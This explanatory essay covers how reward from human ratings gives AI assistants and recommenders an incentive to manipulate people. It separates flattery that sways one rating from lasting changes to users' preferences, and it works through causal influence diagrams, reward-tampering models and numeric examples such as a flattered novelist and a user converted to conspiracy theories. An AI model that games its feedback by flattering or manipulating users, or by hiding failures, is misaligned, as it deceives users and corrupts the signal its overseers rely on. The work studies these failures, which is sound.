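# Manipulating the momentary rating versus changing a person's lasting preferences

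## The rating of an answer and the preferences of the person rating it

Companies train AI assistants partly on how people rate the assistants' answers. Someone scores an answer, presses a thumbs-up button or picks it over another answer, and training then makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Recommender systems, which choose what appears in a social media feed or video queue, rely on clicks in much the same way. Better output usually gets better ratings. But output can also get better ratings by swaying the person's judgement of that same output, or by changing what the person wants from then on.

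Suppose a user pastes the mediocre first chapter of a novel into a chat window and asks whether it is any good. The assistant replies that the prose is stunning and that agents will fight over it, and the user, pleased, presses thumbs-up. The praise may have affected only that rating, by putting the user in a good mood so that they judged the answer more kindly than they would have on a calmer reading. The same user may value blunt criticism as much as ever next week. But the praise may also have begun to change what the user wants. After a month of such answers, they may want admiration from an assistant and find ordinary editing advice cold. They would then give later flattery a thumbs-up because they sincerely prefer it.

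An answer has momentary influence when it affects the rater's judgement in a way that raises the rating. It causes a lasting preference change when it changes what the person wants in a way that persists after the rating and affects later choices. One answer can do both. "Momentary" refers to the rating, and the influence itself may fade in a minute or last for years.

At least one widely used model has flattered users in this way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes weakened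 its primary signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

The episode fits momentary influence well, since people liked the answers immediately. A few days of exposure could hardly show whether anyone came away wanting more flattery than before. The promised remedy of rewarding long-term satisfaction is also less simple than it sounds, because a model could score well by changing what satisfies people.

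### From a rating to a trained model

Training uses a rating in the form of a number, called the reward. It adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which the system chooses its outputs, to make the reward as large as possible. For a chatbot, the policy is the neural network itself, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a conversation.

The best-known way of getting from ratings to a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Engineers begin with a base model that has learned to continue text from a huge body of writing. They then fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses, a step that also stands near the start of OpenAI's description of its own procedure, which Willison (2025) quotes. Next, raters look at two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and say which they prefer. From many such choices the engineers fit a second network, the reward model,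 which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score *r*. The usual assumption is that only the difference between the scores matters:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and a two-point lead for A means that about 88 raters in 100 would pick A. In the last stage, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

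These data do not record why a rater chose A. If confident wording wins comparisons, the reward model will score it higher, whether raters value confidence or the confident tone kept them from checking. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that RLHF collects its comparisons in retrospect. By the time the rater judges an answer, it may already have influenced them through flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission.

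Then there is the question of how far ahead the reward counts. The horizon, *H*, is the number of steps over which training adds reward up, where a step might be one answer or one recommended video. If r₀ is the reward for the present step and r₁ the reward for the next one, training maximises the expected value of

r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍H−1₎

With a horizon of one, only r₀ remains, so each output is judged only by its immediate reward. This is single-step training, also called myopic training, and Carroll and colleagues (2024) place standard RLHF for chatbots close to it. In the novelist's case, single-step training credits the flattering answer with today's thumbs-up but not with anything that happens next month. A horizon of fifty answers would also credit it with the next forty-nine ratings, so an answer that lost a little approval today could still earn more reward overall. Long horizons also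 allow slower kinds of influence. No recommender can get a user addicted in a single step, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could do so gradually.

Papers in this field often say that a system has an "incentive" to influence people. Carroll, Chan and their co-authors define an incentive for a behaviour as existing when the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training. Under this definition, the system need not intend to influence anyone. It may also fail to act on an incentive, for example because it had too little data or because training stopped at a policy that was decent but not optimal.

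### Users and paid strangers

The rater may be the user or a paid annotator who reviews other people's conversations. Developers have long relied on annotators, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that user feedback costs the provider nothing, tracks the satisfaction a business already wants, and could help personalize answers. Users usually give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rather than comparing two answers, so the researchers trained their models with a method that can learn from unpaired ratings.

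For momentary influence, annotators and users differ in how much information the model has about them. It generally has none about the annotator who will judge its answer, so training can favour only tricks that work on annotators on average, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. Users reveal much more about themselves in conversation. If a user mentions being lonely or having just quit a job, the model can use that detail in an answer that would work on them and perhaps on few others. The main exception, according to Williams and colleagues, is that some annotators chat with the model themselves and reveal the same sort of information.

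The difference between annotators and returning users is greater for lasting changes in preference. If an annotator develops a lasting taste for flattery, the system may never receive another rating from that person. A returning user keeps rating answers, and earlier conversations may have changed the preferences behind those ratings. Training could therefore reward the system for changing a returning user's preferences, though whether it does depends on the horizon over which ratings are counted.

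### What changes in a person, and for how long

What changes in a person and how long the change lasts are separate questions about influence, though they are easy to confuse. Manipulating someone's mood can have a lasting effect, and a change in someone's preferences can be temporary, even though the words "mood" and "preferences" may suggest otherwise. Any of the following could happen to the novelist.

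| What changes | Gone soon after the rating | Still there at later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | The praise cheers the writer up for ten minutes | Months of praise leave the writer in generally better spirits |
| Belief | The writer thinks the chapter is finished, until a friend reads it that evening | The writer goes on thinking so and sends it to agents |
| Preference | The writer wants no criticism tonight | The writer comes to want admiration and avoids honest editors |

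Each of these changes can raise the rating of the answer that caused it if the change takes effect before the user submits the rating. Only the change in the bottom-right cell is a lasting change in preferences.

Papers often treat preferences, beliefs and other mental states as one thing. Carroll et al. (2024) use a single symbol, θ, for a person's cognitive state, meaning anything in the person that affects an evaluation, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This does little harm to an analysis of what training rewards, because a changed opinion and a changed taste can both change the next click. The distinction matters more when somebody wants to repair the damage. Information can correct a false belief, at least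 in principle, but a person who now simply likes flattery isn't mistaken about any fact.

Real cases can fit more than one row of the table. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than endless encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She may now believe that the risk is small, feel less anxious about it, or care less about her health, and quite possibly all three.

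The word "preference" doesn't specify a duration either. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking for something. This includes emotional reactions and habits, so a warm feeling towards an answer would count as a preference even if it faded within hours. Economists often infer "revealed" preferences from people's choices, which invites a similar confusion. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes research on the social network X in which the feed's algorithm treated outrage as interest and drifted away from what users cared about. In such a case, a momentary reaction is mistaken for a preference, and nobody's preferences need have changed.

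*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world that illustrates the difference between a temporary and a lasting change. An agent's reward is stored in the positions of two blocks that the agent can push, and the reading is the distance from the base block to the offset block. Say the base sits at 0 and the true reward is 1, so the supervising program puts the offset block at 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 5, the reading jumps to 5, but the next update puts the block back at 1. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −4, the reading is again 5, but updates don't correct it, because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base's old position. Every later reading is therefore 4 too high. Pushing the offset block resembles flattery that sways one verdict, while pushing the base block resembles changing the standard by which the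 person judges everything afterwards. The paper's everyday example is of a lasting change, in which a personal assistant gets its user hooked on addictive games, making the user's wishes easier to predict and satisfy.

People's preferences also shift without any help from software, so a claim that a system changed someone needs a point of comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction baseline, which is how the person would have developed had the system done nothing. A departure from that baseline isn't automatically bad. An assistant that taught the novelist to enjoy tough editing would also have caused a lasting preference change, and Franklin and colleagues accordingly distinguish preference change from preference manipulation. Researchers still dispute where to draw the line between a swayed judgement and a changed preference.

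### Names in the literature

The terms in use overlap and don't correspond neatly to the two effects. "Feedback tampering" comes from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019), where it means an agent's influence on the feedback that trains its reward function. The paper distinguishes tampering, which modifies the process that computes reward, from gaming, which exploits a flaw in that process without changing it. "Feedback tampering" is broad enough to cover both manipulating a single rating and changing the rater's lasting preferences.

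Williams and colleagues found the term "tampering" too broad, or at least too strong, for chatbots that win a thumbs-up by telling people what they want to hear. They reserve it for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing someone's values. They call what they observed "feedback gaming", which means getting good ratings by exploiting weaknesses in how people rate. They concede that either term would fit the mathematics.

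Work on recommender systems has mostly concerned lasting changes to users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans coined the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions through its suggestions, as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) discuss "preference shifts", particularly how long-horizon training creates an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy.

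A warning from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the paper on preference shifts, lies behind both papers. In the book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that an algorithm whose goal is to get as many clicks as possible can do better by making users more predictable than by learning what each one likes and supplying it, because it is easier to pick items that a predictable person will click on. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable in this way. In the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2021, in a passage that Computing's *Social media* quotes, Russell said that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case, the user's mind", to maximise its own reward. In this argument, the reward comes from later clicks. Making someone's politics more extreme may lose the recommender a few clicks today, and it increases the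 reward only if that person is still scrolling next month and the training counts what they click on then.

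## Why influence on a rating pays within a single step

Russell's recommender loses some clicks at first and recovers them later, once its user has become predictable, whereas flattery can raise the reward immediately. The novelist reads the praise, feels pleased and presses thumbs-up, so the reward for that answer already includes any increase the praise caused. To find out when a training set-up rewards this kind of influence, researchers draw the set-up as a graph and look for a particular kind of path.

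### How to read a causal influence diagram

The argument starts with an ordinary causal graph, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with a standard example about a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, which makes the security company call. The burglar, earthquake, alarm and call are nodes, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect: burglar → alarm, earthquake → alarm, alarm → call. The arrows show what would happen if someone changed a node directly. Triggering the alarm yourself makes the phone ring, but it doesn't put a burglar in the house. Effects travel only in the direction of the arrows, and the graph has no loops.

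A causal influence diagram adds a decision-maker. One node is a decision, usually drawn as a square, and at least one other is a utility, which the decision-maker tries to maximize. For a trained system, the utility is the reward. Arrows into the decision, often drawn dotted, show what information is available at the moment of choice. In another example from the same paper, a system recommends how many calories a user should eat. A dotted arrow runs to the recommendation from the user's step count, but not from the user's actual physical activity, because the system cannot measure it.

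The diagram contains no numbers, so calculating anything also requires specifying how each node depends on the nodes that point to it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives every node except the decision a function and a random input that stands for whatever the diagram omits. The policy supplies the decision's function, and it is optimal if no other policy yields a higher expected reward.

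Their example of influence on people is a content recommender. Its designers reward it for clicks and want it to show posts that suit each user's interests. They don't want it to show polarising posts that make the user click more predictably. The diagram has five nodes: the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, the posts it shows, the user's opinions after the posts have had their effect, and the clicks. The posts affect the clicks by two routes:

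- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks

Along the direct route, a user who likes gardening clicks on a post about gardening. The designers worry instead about the route through opinions.

### The criterion, and the counterfactual behind it

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to the reward. In the recommender's diagram, the influenced opinions lie on such a path, and so, trivially, do the clicks. The original opinions do not, because no arrow leads to them from the posts. The paper suggests that the recommender could exploit the path through opinions by, for example, showing posts that stir strong emotions, since it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

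An older concept, the value of control, applies to any variable that a decision-maker would gain from setting if it could. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when no move could cause it. An instrumental control incentive exists only if the decision affects the variable and the variable affects the reward.

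An answer can also influence its own reward by changing the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues (2019) considered a question-answering system that earns reward when its answers turn out to be correct. Suppose such a system, widely respected, predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors read the prediction, lose confidence and pull out, and the company fails, so the prediction is correct and the system earns its reward. The system makes one decision and receives one reward for it, although a week passes in between. "Single-step" refers to how many rewards training adds up for a decision, so a single step can take any amount of time.

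The path test relies on a definition that isolates the part of a decision's effect that passes through X. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so affects students' test scores directly, perhaps because they can watch it twice, and indirectly, because fewer of them attend. To isolate the effect of attendance, we can imagine that the lecture stays offline but that as many students skip it as would have if it were online. The scores in that case are a nested counterfactual, because they are worked out for an offline lecture using the attendance from a hypothetical online one.

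In symbols, X_d is the value that X would have taken under some alternative decision d, and U_{X_d} is the total reward if X took that value while the actual decision stayed as it was. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes

E[U_{X_d} | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes]

That is, giving X the value it would have had under another decision, and changing nothing else by hand, would change the expected reward.

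The proof of the path test has two cases. If no path runs from the decision through X to the reward, then either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the reward, so the swap changes nothing. If there is such a path, we can always construct a case with an incentive. Suppose every variable on the path is 0 or 1, and each one after the decision copies the one before it, so that the reward equals the decision. The best decision is then 1, which gives a reward of 1. Giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the reward to 0. The theorem uses the word "admits" because it guarantees only that some set of numbers produces the incentive, and a real system's numbers may be different.

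### Flattery in numbers

The novelist's case works the same way as the recommender's. The assistant's answer affects the rating through both its merit and the novelist's state of mind. Suppose the novelist, rating out of ten, would give the honest answer 7 and the flattering answer 6 on merit alone, but flattery puts the novelist in a mood that adds 2. The flattering answer then gets 8 and beats the honest one.

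| Answer | Merit | Added by mood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Flattering | 6 | 2 | 8 |

With a horizon of one step, flattery is optimal. If the assistant flatters with probability *p*, its expected reward is 7(1 − *p*) + 8*p*, or 7 + *p*. Every small increase in *p* raises the expected reward, so training can move the assistant from mostly honest answers to constant flattery through small adjustments. The assistant does not need to plan, or to represent the writer's mood as something it could change.

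The nested counterfactual leads to the same conclusion. If the writer gets the flattering answer but has the mood that the honest answer would have produced, the rating falls from 8 to 6. The reward depends on the answer's effect on the writer's mood, so there is an instrumental control incentive on that mood.

An incentive in this technical sense doesn't always make flattery the best policy. If flattery added only half a point, the flattering answer would score 6.5 and the honest one 7. There would still be an instrumental control incentive on mood, because an honest answer given to a flattered writer would score 7.5. Flattery is the better policy only when it adds more to the rating than the answer loses in merit, which here is one point.

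The definition covers good influence as well as bad. A patient explanation of why chapter one needs cutting changes the writer's state of mind, and it may raise the rating by persuading the writer that the advice is sound. Useful answers are supposed to change what people believe. The definition identifies how an answer can earn reward, but someone still has to judge whether the influence is good or bad.

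People also differ in how they respond to praise. Suppose flattery adds two points for only 30 writers in 100 and nothing for the rest. Flattering everyone earns 6.6 on average, less than the 7 for honesty. But if the assistant can tell from the conversation which writers are susceptible, it can flatter those 30 and be honest with the other 70, for an average of 7.3. In the diagram, this requires only a dotted arrow from the conversation to the answer. It is still single-step training, since each answer earns only its own rating.

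The writer's pleasure at the praise might fade a minute after the thumbs-up, or the praise might leave the writer craving admiration for life. In a third case, literary agents reject the chapter and the writer never trusts the assistant again. The flattering answer earns 8 and the honest one earns 7 in all three cases, because the sum contains only one rating, which the writer gave before any of the later effects. Training with a horizon of one therefore neither rewards nor penalizes lasting effects.

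Clickbait can harm the company as well as the user. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, misleading headlines increase engagement now but leave the user disillusioned with later recommendations. Clickbait is the best choice when training counts only the immediate reward (a horizon of one), but may not be when training adds up rewards over more steps.

### The influence has to come before the rating

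An answer can gain reward by influencing the rater's state only if at least part of the output reaches the rater before the rating, the rating depends on the rater's state at that moment, and training rewards that rating. For example, a person who scores a plan before seeing the sales pitch for it cannot be swayed by the pitch. When a program checks whether code passes its tests, the result doesn't depend on anyone's mood. Flattery may affect the answers to a survey, but it earns no reward if no one uses the survey for training. Designers who change the objective are often trying to remove one of these conditions.

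The timing of a rating can change which action is best for the system, even when the horizon is one step. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Before the conversion, Bob scores this at −100 and being left alone at 10. Afterwards, he scores the conspiracy theories at 100. If training uses Bob's judgement from the start of the step, the system does best to leave him alone. But if it uses his judgement after he has seen the material, the system does best to convert him, because that scores 100 rather than 10.

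The type of feedback a recommender collects matters for the same reason. People usually click on a post before they read it, so the headline and picture can influence that click but the article cannot. The article can influence a "like" at the bottom of the page, because the user has read it by then. The recommender in Everitt and colleagues makes a single decision that covers a series of posts, and Carey and colleagues describe its reward as clicks over some period of time. An early post can therefore change the user's opinions and so affect clicks on later ones. If each post were a separate step with its own click as the reward, only what the user saw before clicking could affect that reward.

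The opinions in that diagram may well be lasting, since nothing in it requires them to fade. So a single step can reward a lasting preference change, provided the change takes hold before the rating. Suppose the assistant persuades the novelist that real artists ignore editors. The novelist presses thumbs-up and avoids editors for the next twenty years. Training rewarded this change in what the novelist wants because it was in place when the rating came, and the twenty years added nothing to the reward. To be rewarded, an effect has to last until the rating, which may come three seconds later for a thumbs-up or a week later for a follow-up questionnaire.

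### A reward function that the system can change

So far the rater's state has been one node among several. Everitt and Hutter place the same problem inside a model of many steps, which makes it possible to see exactly which reward the influence reaches first. At each time *t* the world is in a state S_t, the system takes an action A_t, and the reward is

R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

Here Θ_t stands for the settings of the reward function at time t. The user's corrections or the system's own actions can change these settings between steps. When people supply the reward, one can read S_t as the work the system has produced and Θ_t as whatever determines how they score it.

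The reward R1 comes before the action A1, so the first reward A1 can affect is R2. With a horizon of one, R2 is also the only reward that counts for A1. A1 can affect R2 along two kinds of path. Along A1 → S2 → R2, the system gains reward by changing the state of the world, as the designers intended. Along A1 → Θ2 → R2, it gains reward by changing how the reward function scores that state. The second path needs no future action or later reward, so shortening the horizon to a single step does not remove it.

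The paper illustrates the model with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake, which the agent can correct by visiting the user. Two other tiles set the rewards for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on one switches its value between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by setting both values to +1 and then collecting everything. That plan takes several moves only because of the grid's layout, whereas a model that gives a flattering answer can change the judge and receive the score in a single move.

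In the novelist example, the flattering answer is worth 6 but changes the scoring so that it receives 8. The model also includes a fixed reward function, with settings Θ*, that represents what the user intended. Under that function the answer is still worth 6, so the feedback is two points higher than the intended reward.

Other kinds of influence leave the scoring rule alone and change the information it is applied to. Everitt and Hutter model this separately, with an agent that in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. A chatbot could do the equivalent by leaving a failed test out of its answer, so that a rater with sensible standards gives bad work a good score. This kind of influence also affects the first reward after the action.

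The intended settings Θ* carry no time index, and no action affects them. The model therefore separates corrupted feedback from the user's true preference, but only because Everitt and Hutter assumed the distinction at the start. If a month of praise leaves the novelist sincerely wanting admiration, the new taste counts as a departure from Θ*, because the intended reward can't change in this model. Everitt and Hutter say they assume a single fixed task for simplicity, and the assumption suits a grid of rocks and diamonds. It's harder to defend for people, whose tastes change and who have no separate record of what they really want. In the model of Carroll and colleagues, the person's cognitive state can change, and every state the person could reach has its own reward function, none of which is the correct one unless somebody chooses it.

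### A whole answer as one step

RLHF for chatbots looks a lot like the novelist's one-step problem. Carroll and colleagues, describing standard practice as of 2024, note that training generally optimises the reward for the next response, not for the whole conversation. If a step is a complete answer, training is a bandit problem (named after slot machines), in which the system receives some information, makes one choice and gets one reward.

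Influence within a single step can be subtle, because one step can be an answer of a thousand words. In that space a model can pick up on the user's remark about a difficult year, praise their courage, address an objection before they think of it, put the weak point in a subordinate clause and finish on a compliment. Carroll and colleagues make this point about sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A model can in effect infer things about the user's state of mind and tailor its answer accordingly within a single step.

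The same training can also be described with a much longer horizon, by counting each token (a word or piece of a word) as a step. An answer then consists of hundreds of steps, and the rating comes after the last one. Carroll and colleagues show that each token can shift the rater's view a little, and that the rater scores the whole answer only after these shifts. They admit that this description is a stretch, and it also requires the rater to start afresh with each new answer. Still, it explains why single-step training allows elaborate influence. Training rewards an opening sentence that makes the closing one more persuasive, because both come before the rating.

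In the last stage of RLHF, a reward model usually scores the answers and no one reads them. A literal diagram of this stage therefore has no path through a rater's state, and so no instrumental control incentive on that state. But the reward model learned from the ratings of people who had read the answers. If flattery added two points to their ratings, the reward model will tend to predict those two points, and the policy will learn to flatter just as if a person were rating its answers. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, as the reward model does here for the flattered rater.

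### What a diagram can rule out

An arrow from one node to another means that the second may depend on the first, but it doesn't have to. The diagram would look the same if a rater's mood had no effect on the ratings. Everitt and Hutter therefore hold that a diagram can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. If no path runs from the answer through the rater's state to the reward, no choice of numbers will create an instrumental control incentive there. If there is a path, one has to measure how strongly ratings respond to flattery and how much merit an answer loses by flattering. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

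Even a real incentive doesn't determine what a system does, since training may stop short of the optimal policy. Finding out whether a particular chatbot flatters requires testing it.

Ruling out an incentive also depends on drawing the right arrows in the diagram. Everitt and Hutter mention that some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Few people drawing a diagram of that game would think to include an arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps score.

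A system can also influence people without an instrumental control incentive, because the definition leaves out side effects. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an incentive for influence exists whenever every optimal policy moves people away from the inaction baseline. Their example is a system that earns reward only for acting at random. Its reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them. But if the system chooses what people read, random posts could still change what they think.

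## When changing lasting preferences pays

With a horizon of one, nothing that happens after the rating affects what training rewards. With a longer horizon, later ratings count too, so a system can earn reward by changing the person who will give them. People often resist such a change at first, in which case the system, like Russell's recommender, has to lose some reward before it gains any. To work out when the loss is worth it, we need a model in which the person can change.

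### A model with more than one reward function

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the move. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the person has a state as well. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
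- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that move

When a person's preferences can change, the same action can have several scores. A novelist who values criticism might rate a blunt edit 8, but rate the same edit 3 after a month of praise. The model includes both scores but doesn't specify which one to use, so the best policy is undefined until someone chooses.

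One option is to score each step by the person's cognitive state at that step. Carroll and colleagues call the total real-time reward:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , up to step H − 1

A recommender that adds up clicks over many steps maximises something close to this, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Another option is final reward, which scores every step, including the earliest, by the cognitive state θ_H that the person has reached at the end:

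R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , up to step H − 1

A rater who looks back over a whole conversation and gives it one score is doing roughly this.

Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as one more feature of the world in an ordinary MDP either leaves open which θ should be used to evaluate each step or settles this implicitly. The natural reading of such an MDP is that each step is evaluated using the person's θ at that step, which is real-time reward.

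The two totals differ in when the person changes relative to the scoring. Real-time reward scores the first action using θ₀, the person's state before that action has had any effect. An action therefore can't affect its own score, so the model leaves out the momentary influence that lets flattery earn a higher rating in a single step. Any reward from changing the person has to come from later steps. Final reward scores every action after the person has changed, so the change can raise the score of the action that caused it.

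### A change that both selves reject

Carroll and colleagues give a small example in which real-time reward leads to a result that the person doesn't want in either state. The system can either influence the person or do nothing. Influence puts the person in a changed state for the next step, and inaction returns them to their original state. In the original state, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the changed state, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person therefore prefers inaction by 5 points in both states.

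With a horizon of one, inaction wins by 5 to 0. With a horizon of two, there are four possible plans:

| Plan | Real-time reward | Scored by the original self throughout | Scored by the changed self throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction, then inaction | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Influence, then inaction | 0 + 25 = 25 | 5 | 45 |
| Influence, then influence | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Inaction, then influence | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 | 45 |

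Influence followed by inaction is now the best plan. It earns 25, compared with 10 for inaction at both steps, even though each self on its own would choose inaction both times. Over longer horizons, the best plan is to influence the person at every step but the last. Over ten steps, this earns 185, compared with 50 for inaction throughout.

The extra reward comes from the changed self scoring everything 20 points higher, so the system has in effect made the person a more generous rater. One could object that the person may really be better off, as someone might be after treatment for depression, and that the higher scores reflect this. Carroll and colleagues consider this possibility but think the system should respect a preference that both selves share. The objection also assumes that 20 points mean the same thing before and after the change. Ratings alone can't establish that, because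 a happier person and a more lenient one may give identical scores.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

More often, the two selves disagree. When Bob is converted, for example, his score for conspiracy theories rises from −100 to 100, while his score for being left alone falls from 10 to −100. He stays converted only while the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. The table compares leaving Bob alone throughout with showing him conspiracy theories at every step.

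| Horizon | Leave Bob alone (either total) | Convert Bob, real-time reward | Convert Bob, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob yields a total of 100H − 200 over H steps, compared with 10H for leaving him alone. The totals are equal a little after H = 2, so conversion yields more from the third step on. Under final reward, it yields more from the first step, because the converted Bob scores that step too.

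A table in the paper's appendix lists influence as optimal at every horizon in this example. That conflicts with the main text, where conversion becomes worthwhile under real-time reward only from the third step. The arithmetic supports the main text. The appendix entry would be correct for final reward.

A defender of real-time reward might say the example is badly set up because, if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should perhaps grow with the number of steps at stake, until conversion no longer increases total reward. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. The converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, the original Bob could lower his again, and neither would have a reason to stop. The scores therefore have to be set without a contest between the two selves, and then nothing guarantees that the original Bob's objection will outweigh the converted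 Bob's enthusiasm.

The same numbers also fit a more appealing story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These scores match Bob's, so nudging her earns more reward than leaving her alone from the third step under real-time reward and immediately under final reward. But many people who would object to converting Bob would be glad if someone got Diana off the couch. The calculation shows when a lasting change earns more reward, and the result is the same whether or not the change is welcome.

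### When a one-off cost stops mattering

Bob's conversion has a fixed cost at the start and a gain at every later step. With that pattern, a long enough horizon will always favour the change, as Carroll and colleagues prove for a class of Dynamic Reward MDPs that meet the following conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every action has a certain outcome.
- The person has exactly two cognitive states, original and changed.
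- Only a particular action, taken in a state of the world that the system can reach, causes the change.
- The change is irreversible.

Let *a* be the highest long-run average real-time reward per step that any policy can earn without changing the person. Let *b* be the long-run average that some policy can earn once the person has changed. By the theorem, if *b* exceeds *a* by any fixed margin, every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

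The proof relies on a one-time loss being followed by a recurring gain. Reaching the right state and causing the change takes a limited number of steps and can lose only a limited amount of reward. After that, the system gains more than the margin per step on average, so its total reward eventually overtakes that of any policy that leaves the person alone. Because there are finitely many such policies, a single horizon is long enough to beat them all.

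Suppose our novelist dislikes praise at first, and an honest assistant earns 7 points per answer. Another assistant uses its first ten answers to cultivate a taste for admiration, earning 5 points for each, and afterwards earns 8 per answer. It falls 20 points behind, then gains one point per answer, so it is ahead from the thirty-first answer. If cultivating the taste had put it 2,000 points behind, it would still pull ahead, but only after about 2,000 more answers.

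"Long enough" may therefore mean longer than any horizon in use. Training also often discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γᵏ, with γ below 1. The theorem adds rewards without discounting. With discounting, even an endless series of gains may never make up for the initial loss. In Bob's case, with unlimited steps, conversion yields a higher discounted total only if γ is above 0.55.

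Bob's example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, since he recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone, so the direct calculation is needed to show that converting him is worthwhile for the system. The theorem also doesn't cover real people, who have more than two cognitive states and respond unpredictably. Still, the reasoning suggests looking outside the model for changes that have a one-time downside for the system but raise ratings for as long as the person keeps giving them.

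### What a longer horizon makes possible, and what it brings to light

The horizon also determines which changes a system can learn to bring about. If a change takes at least N steps, a system trained on episodes shorter than N steps never completes it, so it can't learn that the change is rewarded. This assumes that the horizon is as short as it appears, but repeated retraining can make it longer. The limit applies to good changes too, so a tutor trained over three exchanges can't learn to teach something that takes twenty.

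A longer horizon thus gives a system more ways to change people and more time to make up for the reward it loses in doing so. But it can also remove an incentive to manipulate them, because the total reward then reflects later harm. Clickbait is the standard example, since it disillusions users and so lowers later rewards that a short horizon leaves out.

According to Carroll and colleagues, who cite a 2019 talk by M. Chen, YouTube successfully tested longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. In an earlier paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues note the irony that platforms adopting long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait also make room for slower manipulation, which would probably be harder to detect and measure. A longer horizon could remove the incentive for clickbait while creating one for addiction, because the two kinds of influence are rewarded over different horizons.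 Nobody has yet established how often commercial recommenders find such long-term strategies.

The benefit of a longer horizon also depends on how the system uses it. If training treats the horizon as the length of an episode, the best policy in the clickbait example is to show news until the final step and then switch to clickbait, because there is no later step in which the disillusionment could reduce the reward. A system that looks two or more steps ahead and replans at every step never reaches that final step, so it keeps showing news.

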